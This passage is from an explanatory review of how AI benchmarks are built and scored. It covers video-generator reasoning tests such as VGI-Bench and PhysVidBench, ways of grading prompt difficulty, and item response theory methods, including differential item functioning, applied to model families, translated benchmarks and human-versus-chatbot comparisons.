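The score of 0% seems to contradict the Google survey, in which Veo 3 solved a 4×4 Sudoku in eight of 12 attempts. But the survey used one puzzle and a prompt written for Veo 3, while Cai and colleagues used many puzzles and the same style of prompt for every model. Their result is good evidence that the earlier success does not extend to Sudokus in general. The puzzles are not beyond current AI, though, since two versions of Gemini 3 solved about 65% of them as text.

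A score of zero also hides any differences between the three models. One might fill in most of a grid correctly while another destroys it, and both would fail. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this floor effect and add that their human-designed difficulty levels may not match what is hard for a particular model.

On mazes, Veo 3 scored 3.67% and the other two video models scored 0%. Some of these mazes are only 3×3, yet Veo 3's score is far below the 78% for 5×5 mazes in the Google study. Part of the difference is that the 78% counts the best of ten attempts, but even that result implies a single-attempt rate of at least 14%. The rest may come from larger mazes in the set, the prompts or the stricter checks.

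Cai and colleagues also tested image generators, which draw the whole solution at once. Nano Banana Pro scored 9.17% on mazes and 7.00% on Sudokus, higher than every video model. This counts against the idea that producing a solution frame by frame is itself an advantage, although there are more chances to break a rule in a video than in a single picture.

The video models did best on everyday physics. Sora 2 passed 76% of the tests of basic physical interactions, such as those between solids and fluids. But the tests used only 25 prompts, and a language model judged the results. Its verdicts matched human ones on just 65% of the Veo 3 physics videos that people checked.

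### VGI-Bench: tasks chosen to be partly feasible

He, Wei and colleagues (August 2026) designed *VGI-Bench* to avoid tasks that are trivial or hopeless for current models. They tried two of the easiest examples of each proposed task on several leading generators, including Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. They accepted a task only if at least one model solved it and at least one failed, and revised it otherwise. The benchmark has 810 examples across 27 tasks, at three levels of difficulty. The tasks include driving a toy car through a maze, packing a bag and untangling cables.

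A model called Gemini 3 Flash scores each video in two ways. Completeness is 1 if the video reaches the goal, 0.5 if it makes real progress and 0 if it fails. The rubric score measures how well the video keeps to the rules. Each rule contributes 1/(x + 1), where x is the number of violations, and the rubric score is the average over the rules. The final score is

final score = completeness × rubric score

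A motionless video breaks few rules but scores 0 because its completeness is 0. On many measures of visual quality, it would still earn some points. A video that reaches the goal but breaks one of five rules once scores 0.9, and one that gets partway without breaking any scores 0.5.

The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, but He and colleagues also report that only 14.0% of its videos reached the goal without breaking any rule.

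| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 59 | 52 | 42 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 53 | 42 | 36 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 47 | 35 | 29 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 39 | 30 | 27 | 32.0 | 5.3% |

The scores by level are calculated from the results for four groups of tasks. Seedance would have scored 59 with only the easy examples and 42 with only the hard ones. Its overall score of 51.0 depends on including equal numbers of each.

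The rule for accepting tasks also affects the score. Suppose designers propose 100 tasks and keep only those that some models pass and others fail. If every model passes 30 tasks, no model passes another 30, and the best model passes half of the remaining 40, its score is 50% both before and after filtering. If every model passes 60, none passes 10, and the best model passes half of the other 30, filtering lowers its score from 75% to 50%. If every model passes 10, none passes 60, and the best model again passes half of the rest, filtering raises its score from 25% to 50%. The filtered score is the same in all three cases, although the best model passes three times as many of the original tasks in the second case as in the third.

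A score from a benchmark tuned in this way therefore cannot measure what share of visual reasoning tasks a model can do. If designers retuned the tasks for each generation of models, the score would also be a poor measure of progress, because the best model might score around 50 every time. Measuring progress would require testing old and new models on the same fixed set of tasks.

The tuning helps when comparing models, because tasks that every model passes or fails cannot separate them. Seedance leads at every level, so it would stay first under any mix of levels. The order of Kling 3.0 and MiniMax-H3 is less secure, because Kling is ahead on the easy examples and behind on the others. The judge also agreed with human preferences between two videos only 73% of the time, so a difference of 0.4 points means little.

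The filter is loose, as He and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a sanity check. If five models each try a task once with a 10% chance of success, at least one solves it 41% of the time, so a task can pass because of one lucky video. The filter also covers only the easiest examples. On the hard structured puzzles, such as mazes and the Tower of Hanoi, four of the nine main models produced no fully correct videos.

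Human results help to show that these failures are not due to broken tasks. People solved 97.1% of the examples they tried, and 84% of the hard structured puzzles among them. The participants had co-authored the benchmark. They drew or described their solutions, whereas the models also had to animate theirs, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in reasoning.

He and colleagues partly separated the two by giving three models the full solution in the prompt, for example every turn in a maze. Scores on the seven tasks they tried improved only modestly, and the weakest model's scores hardly improved. Much of the models' difficulty therefore lies in carrying out a solution on screen, even when they are given it.

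### What a single success can establish

Defenders of the claim that video generators can reason argue that any success on a task the model wasn't trained on is informative. For example, one valid maze solution is evidence of some relevant ability if the model is unlikely to have found it by luck. Wiedemer and colleagues add that every score is a lower bound, since a better prompt might produce a higher one. They compare Veo 3 with GPT-3, an early language model that did worse than specialized systems on many tasks but led to models that replaced most of them. They also found that scores kept rising as Veo 3 was given more attempts, up to ten, which suggests that further training could make the occasional successes more frequent.

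The argument is sound if the claim is only that a model can do a task at all. Veo 3's maze results meet its conditions fairly well, because a program checked every path and Veo 2 scored much lower on the same mazes. The evidence is weaker for tasks with one success in 12 attempts. If the researchers mistakenly counted 2% of failed videos as successes, a task that Veo 3 could never do would still have a 22% chance of at least one apparent success.

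If evaluators treat every score as a lower bound, no result can count against the claim that a model can reason, because any failure can be blamed on the prompt. They can avoid this by fixing the tasks, prompts and number of attempts before they see any results. They also need to say which system they are testing. *TiViBench* reports that repeatedly revising the prompts raised the open model Wan2.1's score from 8.4% to 18.2%, but GPT-4o compared the videos and wrote the revisions. The higher score is therefore for the two models together, and GPT-4o may have done some of the reasoning.

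As developers respond to these benchmarks, it also matters more whether a model has already been trained on a task. He and colleagues compared Wan2.2 with a version that other researchers had trained on a million synthetic puzzle examples. The training raised the overall score from 21.6 to 40.2, which supports the prediction that further training would help. The gain was 40.5 points on tasks similar to the training puzzles, 17.1 on partly similar tasks, and 6.2 on dissimilar ones. Solving a maze is therefore much weaker evidence of general visual reasoning if the model was trained on mazes.

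He and colleagues also looked for signs of reasoning inside the process that generates a video. The models they studied start from random noise and remove it in 40 steps, working on the whole video at once. They compared the partly finished videos at successive stages for 117 examples from four open models. At each stage, the visible solution changed from wrong to right in fewer than 1% of cases, and it never did so after the fourth step. Between the tenth and twentieth steps, it changed from one wrong answer to another in about a quarter of cases. These models seem to settle on an answer early and then add detail to it. But they solve few puzzles, so a stronger model such as Seedance 2.0 might correct itself more often.

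## How hard a prompt is for an image or video generator

Unlike a maze, which a designer can make harder by adding squares, a prompt for a video of hands flattening a domed cake with a tea towel has no setting for difficulty. Evaluators grade prompts like this by the kind of content they ask for, the complexity of their text, or how well generators do on them. The first two methods give a grade before any generator has run, but the third needs results first and can lead to circular arguments.

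### Rules about content

*DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades prompts for image generators by the kind of constraint they contain. Its system keeps writing new prompts so that developers cannot tune a generator to a published list. It breaks nearly 15,000 long image descriptions into parts, such as subjects, settings and constraints, and recombines them. A language model then turns each combination into a prompt. To test how well images match their prompts, the system draws each prompt from one of four difficulty modes with equal probability. The last column of the table is hypothetical.

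| Mode | Main constraints | Success rate of an imaginary generator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Attributes such as colour, actions and states | 90% |
| Medium | The same, plus counting and short text | 70% |
| Hard | Spatial relations, counting and short text | 50% |
| Hard long-text | Long text | 10% |

With equal shares of easy, medium, hard and long-text prompts, the imaginary generator averages 55%. If 60% of users' requests were easy, 30% medium, 9% hard and 1% long text, it would succeed on about 80% of them. An equal mix is therefore itself a target distribution, and it gives long text a great deal of weight. Long text makes up a quarter of the prompts, but only 621 of the roughly 68,600 constraints that Wang and colleagues extracted (0.9%) involve it. One prompt is for a statue with a label on its chest that describes an ornate pair of demitasse cups and saucers.

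DynT2I-Eval uses ratings rather than an average: a judge model compares two generators' images for the same prompt, and the system updates the ratings after each batch of 15 prompts. The mix of prompts still affects the results. For example, a generator that wins 80% of comparisons on long text and 45% on everything else wins 54% overall if long text is one of four equally common prompt types, but only 45% if it makes up 1% of prompts.

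Comparing images in pairs hides how hard a prompt is. The judge declares a tie when both images satisfy the prompt to a similar degree, whether both are right or both are equally wrong.

Content rules keep generators' results from influencing the grades. But the modes overlap, so a single prompt's grade is only a rough guide. A counting prompt can be medium or hard, and one medium example asks for a frog with red toes, which tests an attribute just as easy prompts do. The grades also reflect only how hard a prompt is to match. SDXL, an older image generator, came last of 12 at matching prompts but second for the beauty of its images, which Wang and colleagues test with simpler prompts.

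### Length as a measure of difficulty

*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) uses prompt length to adjust for prompt difficulty. A language model that can process images writes a prompt, scores the generator's image and then rewrites the prompt. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. In the adaptive setting, the model makes the prompt more complex if the score is above 0.6 and simpler if it is below 0.4. Each generator gets 20 prompts, in four sequences of five.

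This keeps the prompts informative. When every generator got the same sequence of ever harder prompts, 70% of the scores were 0.1 or lower. In the adaptive setting, about 30% were. But generators now have different prompts, so their plain averages are not comparable. Chen and colleagues instead weight each score by the number of words in its prompt:

generator's score = sum of (score × words) / sum of words

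If a generator scores 0.9 on a 15-word prompt and 0.3 on a 45-word prompt, its plain average is 0.60. Its average weighted by word count is 0.45, because the longer prompt counts three times as much.

However, this formula does not fully correct for unequal prompts, because it divides by the total number of words in the generator's own prompts. If a weak generator scores 0.5 on each of its 15-word prompts and a strong one scores 0.5 on each of its 45-word prompts, both get a weighted average of 0.5. The Rasch model would rate the strong generator's ability higher, because it adds the prompts' difficulty to what the success rate implies.

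Even so, the weighted scores rank about 76% to 81% of the pairs among eight generators in the same order as three established benchmarks. This is probably because five prompts are too few for the rewriting to cancel out a strong generator's lead.

Chen and colleagues chose word count after comparing several measures of text complexity. They used Kendall's τ, which is −1 if a longer prompt always has a lower score and 0 if there is no relationship.

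| Measure | Same sequence for every generator | Adaptive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| Syllable count | −0.42 | −0.29 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade level (reading difficulty) | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| Average word length | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Average syllables per word | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Only the measures that depend on length tracked difficulty. The rewriting makes a prompt harder by adding objects, attributes and relations, which takes more words, while using longer words does not give the generator more to draw.

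The link between prompt length and score is still weak. A τ of −0.28 means that if two prompts differ in both length and score, the longer one has the lower score about 64% of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that the adaptive setting shortens prompts after failures, which weakens the link between length and the number of rewrites. The setting also gives stronger generators longer prompts, and their higher scores probably hide some of the effect of length.

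Chen and colleagues do not regard prompt length as a general measure of difficulty. When they compared only prompts that had been rewritten the same number of times, τ ranged from −0.03 for the starting prompts, where length was almost unrelated to difficulty, to −0.30 at the tenth step. Word count mainly reflects how many times a prompt has been rewritten, so there is little reason to expect it to indicate difficulty in prompts written another way.

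### Why complex prompts can show a weak correlation

*LoCoT2V-Bench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the complexity of a prompt relates to the quality of long generated videos. Its 234 prompts describe several scenes each and average 249 words. A language model graded the complexity of each prompt from 1 to 10, based on its content, structure and number of requirements. Videos from more complex prompts tended to score lower on all five aspects of quality, but the correlations were weak. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the small variation in complexity, since almost all of the prompts are complex. The average grade is 8.7, compared with 2.5 for the prompts of VBench-Long, an extension of VBench to longer videos.

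Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Suppose each extra grade of complexity lowers a video's score by 5 points, and everything else that affects the score adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the prompts are spread evenly over grades 1 to 10, the correlation between complexity and score is −0.82. If they cover only grades 8 to 10, it is −0.38, although each grade still lowers the score by 5 points.

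Combining results from different generators weakens the correlation further. Zheng and colleagues calculated their correlation across the videos of all 17 generators, which vary greatly in quality. If differences between generators add a standard deviation of 15 points to the example, the correlation for grades 8 to 10 falls to −0.22. Comparing prompts within each generator would remove this effect.

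A weak correlation could also mean that the complexity grades are a poor measure of difficulty. Results by subject give some reason to doubt that longer prompts are harder. The nature prompts are the shortest on average, and those about virtual worlds are the longest. SkyReels-V2 matched its prompts better on virtual worlds (49%) than on nature (36%), and LongLive scored 44% on both. CausVid did worse on the longer prompts, with 31% on virtual worlds and 38% on nature. An evaluator could measure the effect of complexity by running the same generators on simple and complex prompts and scoring all the videos the same way.

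### Groups based on performance

*PhysVidBench* (Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues, 2025) grades prompts by how well video generators do on them. The benchmark has 383 prompts about everyday physics, many of which involve unusual uses of household objects. One is for a video of someone separating an egg yolk by sucking it into a plastic bottle. Each prompt also has an enriched version that describes the materials and forces in more detail.

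One model writes eight descriptions of a video, and another uses only those descriptions to answer about 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a yolk moved into a bottle. The video's score is the share of questions answered "yes". When Sanli and colleagues paired the questions with videos made from other prompts, the videos scored only about 3% to 4%.

The prompts are grouped by the average score of four open models: Cosmos, HunyuanVideo, MAGI-1 and Wan2.1. Prompts with an average above 40% are medium, those from 20% to 40% are hard, and those below 20% are very hard. There is no easy group. The table gives the scores of the larger version of Wan2.1, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

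| Wan2.1 14B | Medium (123 prompts) | Hard (160) | Very hard (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched prompts | 61.5% (56.5–66.4) | 37.0% (34.2–40.0) | 18.0% (15.5–20.6) |
| Base prompts | 56.7% (50.7–62.4) | 34.3% (31.4–37.3) | 18.2% (15.4–21.3) |

The intervals do not overlap, and Sanli and colleagues found the same for all ten open models they tested. But the prompts were grouped partly by Wan2.1's own scores, so a gap between the groups was guaranteed. It is circular to call a prompt very hard because Wan2.1 failed it and then explain the failure by the prompt's difficulty.

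Chance alone can produce large gaps in this way. Suppose all the prompts are equally hard, and every generator's videos score 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A prompt's average score across four generators then has a standard deviation of 12.5 points. About a fifth of the prompts would average above 40% and another fifth below 20%. The three groups would average about 47%, 30% and 13%. With enough prompts, their confidence intervals would not overlap, because the intervals are calculated as if the groups had been chosen without using the scores.

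Sanli and colleagues apparently set the difficulty groups with the enriched prompts, then generated new videos from the base versions and scored them with the same questions. In the new videos, the gap between Wan2.1's medium and very hard scores narrowed only from 43.5 points to 38.5. It would have disappeared if the groups had been due to luck. Luck therefore explains little of the original gap, and part of the narrowing may come from the base prompts being less detailed.

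This check rules out lucky videos, but it cannot show that the groups hold for other generators. It is better to set the groups with one set of generators and test them on another. The published results allow this because CogVideoX, LTX-Video and VideoCrafter2 were not used to set the groups. The last column below is calculated from the scores.

| Generator | Helped set the groups | Medium | Hard | Very hard | Medium to very hard, in logits |
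|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 14B | Yes | 59.2% | 39.2% | 22.2% | 1.6 |
| HunyuanVideo | Yes | 52.6% | 33.5% | 15.9% | 1.8 |
| MAGI-1 | Yes | 60.5% | 35.2% | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| Wan2.1 14B | Yes | 61.5% | 37.0% | 18.0% | 2.0 |
| CogVideoX 2B | No | 49.8% | 28.2% | 11.6% | 2.0 |
| CogVideoX 5B | No | 39.2% | 22.0% | 11.3% | 1.6 |
| LTX-Video | No | 41.2% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 1.9 |
| VideoCrafter2 | No | 44.5% | 23.1% | 10.7% | 1.9 |

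The average gap is about 1.9 logits both for the four generators that helped set the groups and for the others. The groups therefore reflect a difficulty that these generators share, since the gap would be clearly smaller for the others if the groups mostly reflected luck or quirks of the first four.

That difficulty may still come partly from the questions. One is whether a garlic clove audibly cracks, and another is whether gravity was mentioned as affecting drops of paint. A written description of a video will rarely support a "yes" to either, however good the video is. A prompt with several such questions would look very hard for every generator, so testing the groups on new generators would not reveal the problem.

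Ratings of the prompts' content support their division into difficulty groups. Sanli and colleagues had a language model grade each prompt from 1 to 3 on the complexity of the action, the physical principle and the use of the objects. The three grades add up to an average of 4.75 for medium prompts, 5.36 for hard ones and 6.10 for very hard ones. Prompts with several steps and less obvious physics tend to be harder, although the differences are modest on a scale from 3 to 9.

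### Choosing the prompts that one model failed

Other developers use a single model to find hard prompts. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has 20 prompts for each of 197 actions, mostly sports and physical activities. People rated each video from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt and, separately, on how well it followed everyday physics. A video passes if it scores at least 4 on both.

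Bansal and colleagues built a hard subset from the 60 actions for which CogVideoX-5B generated videos that failed to follow the prompt and the physics. These include pole vaulting, tossing pizza dough and bending an object until it breaks. The best generator, Wan2.1-14B, passed 32.6% of the full set and 22% of the hard subset. The hard subset contains 1,200 of the 3,940 prompts, so if the rated videos have the same proportions, Wan2.1 passed about 37% of the others. Wan2.1 had no role in the selection, so its lower pass rate on the hard subset is good evidence that the chosen actions are harder for more than one model.

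The hard subset does not allow a fair comparison between CogVideoX-5B and other models. For example, suppose three imaginary models, X, Y and Z, each pass 50 of 100 prompts. Y passes 15 of the 50 prompts that X fails. Z is related to X, with similar training, and gets the same result as X on 90 of the 100 prompts.

| Imaginary model | All 100 prompts | The 50 that X failed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 0% |
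| X's relative | 50% | 10% |
| Y | 50% | 30% |

X, Y and a relative of X are equally good on the full set of prompts, but keeping only the prompts on which X did badly puts Y far ahead. The relative has many of X's weaknesses, so its score falls almost as much as X's.

Generating new videos would help X a little, since some of its failures were bad luck. Choosing whole actions instead of single prompts, as Bansal and colleagues did, also reduces luck's role, because each action has 20 prompts. Neither step removes the effect of real weaknesses. If CogVideoX-5B is unusually bad at pole vaulting, that weakness will count more heavily in the hard subset than another model's trouble with an action CogVideoX-5B handles well.

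Using several unrelated models to choose the prompts spreads this disadvantage among them but does not eliminate it. A fairer comparison would judge each model on prompts that are hard for all unrelated models, regardless of its own results. The hard sets would then differ slightly between models, so the evaluator would need to adjust for their difficulty, for example with the Rasch model.

### What an item response model would need

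Item response theory could replace these groups with a difficulty estimate for each prompt. PhysVidBench covers only 12 generators, too few for precise estimates, so this would require results from more generators and several videos per prompt.

The statistical model should also use graded scores. VideoPhy-2's pass mark treats a rating of 3 the same as a rating of 1, which discards information about how close a video came. A graded response model keeps it by giving each prompt a separate difficulty for reaching each rating:

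P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Suppose the generator's ability θ is 0, the prompt's discrimination a is 1, and the difficulties of reaching ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2. The generator then has an 88% chance of at least a 2, 73% of at least a 3, 38% of at least a 4 and 12% of a 5. This model can represent two prompts that have the same chance of a 4 but lead to complete failure at different rates.

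PhysVidBench's yes-or-no questions need different treatment because answers about the same video depend on each other. If the yolk never appears, the video fails every question about its movement. If the correlation between answers is 0.3, 11 questions about one video provide about as much information as three independent ones. An analysis that ignored this would greatly overstate the precision of the difficulty estimates. Adding a term for each video would account for the shared failures.

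Errors by the judge also distort the estimated difficulties. In the four-parameter model described earlier, the share of failed videos that the judge accepts acts like the guessing parameter, and the share of successful videos that it rejects lowers the upper limit. If these shares are 10% and 20%, a prompt that no generator can satisfy has a measured pass rate of 10%, and one that every generator satisfies has a measured pass rate of 80%. A Rasch model fitted to such data would underestimate the difficulty of impossible prompts and overestimate the difficulty of trivial ones.

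Pass rates alone cannot separate these errors from the properties of the prompts, so people would have to label some of the same videos. The labels would need to cover several generators, because a judge may be more accurate for some than for others. In PhysVidBench, the correlation between automatic and human scores ranges from 0.45 for Wan2.1 to 0.69 for MAGI-1. That comparison used 30 randomly chosen prompts, so only about eight would be expected to come from the very hard group. False passes distort pass rates most where true successes are rare, so the labels should include a larger share of videos from the hardest prompts.

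## Items that are harder for some models than for others

Even with accurate labels for every video, a single difficulty value for a prompt is misleading if the prompt is harder for one family of generators than for another of equal ability. This is differential item functioning (DIF), defined in the first section. Testing organisations have long checked school exams for DIF to find questions that disadvantage a group of students.

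### How evaluators measure DIF

Mantel and Haenszel published the most widely used method in 1959. It has three steps:

1. The evaluator sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability, usually by their scores on the other items.
2. Within each band, the evaluator compares how often the two groups pass the item.
3. A weighted formula combines the bands into a single odds ratio, α.

For two groups X and Y, with n results in a band,

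α = Σ(Y's passes × X's failures / n) / Σ(X's passes × Y's failures / n)

where Σ means a sum over the bands. If α is 1, the item is equally hard for both groups. If it is above 1, the item favours Y.

The counts in the next table are invented. X and Y are families of ten video generators each, and every generator makes ten videos for the same prompt. The bands are based on the generators' scores on other prompts.

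| Ability band | Family X passes | Family Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 20 (20%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Middle | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| High | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All | 46 of 100 (46%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

The numerator is 18 × 16/70 + 18 × 18/60 + 15 × 20/70 = 13.8, and the denominator is 4 × 32/70 + 12 × 12/60 + 30 × 5/70 = 6.4, so α is about 2.2. This means that among generators of similar ability, Y's odds of passing are more than twice X's. The overall pass rates differ by only 5 points because X has more strong generators, which hides how hard the prompt is for X's generators.

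School testers convert α to another scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) gives the usual categories. DIF is negligible if the result has an absolute value below 1 or is not statistically significant, large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1, and intermediate otherwise. The invented prompt's result has an absolute value of 1.8, but with a standard error of about 0.8 it isn't significantly above 1, so its DIF is intermediate.

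Even that assumes 200 independent videos. If results from the same generator have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error nearly doubles and the difference is no longer significant. Maeda and Lu say that a DIF analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers in each group, and extra videos from the same ten generators are a poor substitute for more generators.

In item response theory, the evaluator measures differential item functioning (DIF) as b_X − b_Y, the difference in the item's difficulty between X and Y. Under the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio α estimates this difference, here 0.77 logits. If a generator from Y has a 50% chance of succeeding on the prompt, an equally able one from X has a 32% chance.

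A third method, logistic regression, predicts success from ability, group and the interaction between them, so it can also detect an item that favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability. The Mantel-Haenszel formula can miss such an item because it averages across ability levels, and the opposite differences can cancel out.

None of the three methods can distinguish between every prompt being one logit harder for X and X's generators being one logit less able, because both would produce the same results. DIF can therefore show only that an item is harder for a group relative to other items. Evaluators often align the two groups' scales using anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for both groups.

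### Translated benchmarks

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for DIF between English questions and their translations. The groups they compared were language versions of a benchmark, each answered by the same set of just over 100 language models. They used two benchmarks: MGSM, with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, with 400 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects in seven languages.

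They fitted the Rasch model to each language separately. They chose as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, which gave 63 anchors for MGSM. They used these to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested whether each remaining item's difficulty had shifted. If the language models are worse in Swahili overall, they also fail the Swahili anchors more often, so the alignment removes that general difference.

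| Benchmark | Tested items with significant DIF | Range across languages | Mean size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 logits |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 logits |

A shift of 1.14 logits lowers a 50% chance of success to 24%. The percentages of items with differential item functioning (DIF) exclude the anchor items, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If none of MGSM's anchors has DIF, about 36% of all items in the benchmark do.

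Global MMLU has the larger mean shift but the smaller share of significant items, which suggests that its difficulty estimates are noisier. With 103 language models, the standard error of a shift is at least 0.28 logits for an item that half of them pass, and about 0.8 for one that 97% pass. Random error makes the average size of the shifts positive even if no item's true difficulty has changed. Swahili also has a large effect on the Global MMLU average, with significant DIF on 69% of items, compared with an average of 24% for the other five languages.

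Several things could cause the shifts. Dhar and colleagues cite earlier findings that translating an exam can change its format, the difficulty of its wording and how familiar its content is to readers. A translation may also contain a mistake, or a language model may have seen the English original in training but not the translation. We cannot tell from the size of a shift which of these happened.

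The order of items from easy to hard was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. Yet science, technology and mathematics had the highest share of items with significant DIF, 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. These results can both be true if the science items differ widely in difficulty, because an item's difficulty can then shift a lot without changing the order.

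Discrimination was much less consistent across languages than difficulty. On MGSM, agreement between languages under the two-parameter model was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means that every language puts the items in the same order. The most informative items in English may therefore not be the most informative in Telugu. All the language models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may show different shifts.

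### A map of models and items

A DIF test needs groups that the evaluator has chosen in advance. The latent space model that Luo and colleagues applied to BIG-Bench Hard can reveal differences without them. It places every language model and every item on a two-dimensional map and adds the distance d between them to the Rasch formula:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b − d)))

If two items have the same difficulty b, a language model has a better chance of passing the one closer to it on the map. Items close to each other tend to suit the same language models.

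The map separates items by their correct answer. In a navigation task, the 105 items with the answer "Yes" form one cluster and the 145 with the answer "No" form another. Results on Web of Lies, a logic task about who is telling the truth, show why items separate this way.

| Language model | Correct when the answer is "Yes" | Correct when the answer is "No" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 of 122 | 0 of 128 | 49% |
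| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 of 122 | 128 of 128 | 51% |
| calme | 111 of 122 | 118 of 128 | 92% |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma each almost certainly repeated a single answer for every question. A single difficulty number averages over such models, so an item whose correct answer is "Yes" can look moderately hard when BgGPT passes every item of that kind and Hebrew-Gemma passes none. The items each model passes are easy for it only because the correct answer matches the one it always gives, which takes no relevant skill.

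Part of this pattern comes from the scoring method. In a separate test of 18 language models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed only whether they scored the option labels, such as "A", or the text of the options. Items with the same correct option clustered more strongly when they scored the labels.

Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each language model gains or loses from the distribution of correct answers. A version of Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 of the 5,761 questions correctly, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 3,239. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of the answer distribution from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th among 1,348 language models, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

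Exactly one of the two models was correct on 2,158 questions, or 37%. Two language models that each answered a random 56% correctly would differ on about 49%, so this share is not surprisingly high. Better evidence that language models suit different items comes from predicting held-out results. After Luo and colleagues accounted for tasks and correct answers, adding the map still improved the predictions in all ten tests.

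The adjusted ranking may not be better. For 17 of the language models, Luo and colleagues could compare it with a ranking based on the text of the options, which doesn't depend on labels. The adjustment lowered the correlation with that ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. An evaluator who suspects that a model is biased toward certain labels should therefore change the scoring method instead of relying on a statistical correction.

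### When DIF reflects a real difference in skill

An item can show differential item functioning (DIF) without being unfair. Maeda and Lu studied 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American students in grades 3 to 11. They trained language models to predict each question's DIF from its text, then calculated which words contributed most to the predictions. The text explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, and between 4% and 20% for seven other pairs of groups.

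Many of the influential words, such as "summarize" and "multiplication", describe content that the tests were meant to cover. Words that favoured girls often came from writing questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Most questions test other skills, so the total mainly reflects those, and a difference in writing shows up on the writing questions. Some associations are harder to justify by content. Names such as John, Karen and Aaron tended to favour White students, although this doesn't prove that changing the names would remove the DIF.

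The same effect can occur with coding agents. Suppose a suite has 80 database tasks and 20 interface tasks. Compared with family Y, family X is one logit better at interface tasks than at database tasks. If the two families have the same average ability on the whole suite, the interface tasks are 0.8 logits easier for X than for Y, and the database tasks are 0.2 logits harder. By the school thresholds, the first difference is large and the second is negligible, so the analysis flags only the interface tasks. If the suite had 80 interface tasks and 20 database tasks, it would flag the database tasks instead.

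DIF is therefore a reason to investigate an item. If the gap comes from a skill the benchmark is meant to measure, the item should stay. Three checks can help determine whether the gap reflects a real difference in skill, a faulty item, or exposure to the item in training.

| Check | Real difference in skill | Faulty item | Training exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new items that need the same skill | The gap remains | The gap disappears | The gap disappears |
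| Read the answers that failed | They are wrong | Some are right | They are wrong |
| Train one copy of a model with the item and one without | Little change | Little change | Only the copy that saw the item does better |

These checks can give mixed results. For example, a model trained on many similar items may have gained a real but narrow skill, in which case the gap would remain on new items of the same kind. The third check is also expensive, and outsiders can rarely do it.

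*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* splits the language models into two halves by owner and selects items only if their differential item functioning (DIF) is among the largest fifth in both halves. It then pairs 250 of these items with similar items that have less DIF. Two other language models label the content of each item without being given its DIF or the family it favours, because reviewers who know which group a gap favours can easily invent a reason for it.

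Training exposure is hard to detect from existing results. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested an approach that treats language models released after a benchmark as exposed to it. The approach estimates a model's ability from all the other benchmarks, so that exposure to the one under test cannot inflate the estimate. Because newer models also differ from older ones in skill, the paper averaged the exposure effects for each benchmark in two ways and treated opposite signs as evidence that something else was distorting the comparison. METR's comparison of public and private tasks had a similar problem, because the two sets also contained different kinds of work.

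### Humans, developers and scaffolds

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared students with six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two tests. One had 22 chemistry questions and was taken by 931 students. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 test-takers. Each chatbot took each test 20 times.

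Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. Two chemistry experts reviewed the ten from the chemistry test. Chatbots did better than students of equal ability on questions with strict rules, such as tracking a solution's concentration through several steps (92% correct, compared with 43% for students). They did worse on incomplete diagrams of particles in a solution (on one, 48% of chatbot attempts were correct, compared with 92% for students) and on long calculations that depended on subtle wording.

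The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 46 of the 62 questions. Zeinfeld and colleagues considered it too noisy, partly because of a placebo test in which they replaced the chatbots with random students, so that no question should show DIF. However, their counts imply that the method flagged only about 3% of questions in the placebo runs, below the 5% their significance level allows.

Their results also show the two methods giving opposite directions for all 20 questions that both flagged. Disagreement on every one looks more like a labeling error than noise, and the raw scores suggest that the Mantel-Haenszel labels are reversed.

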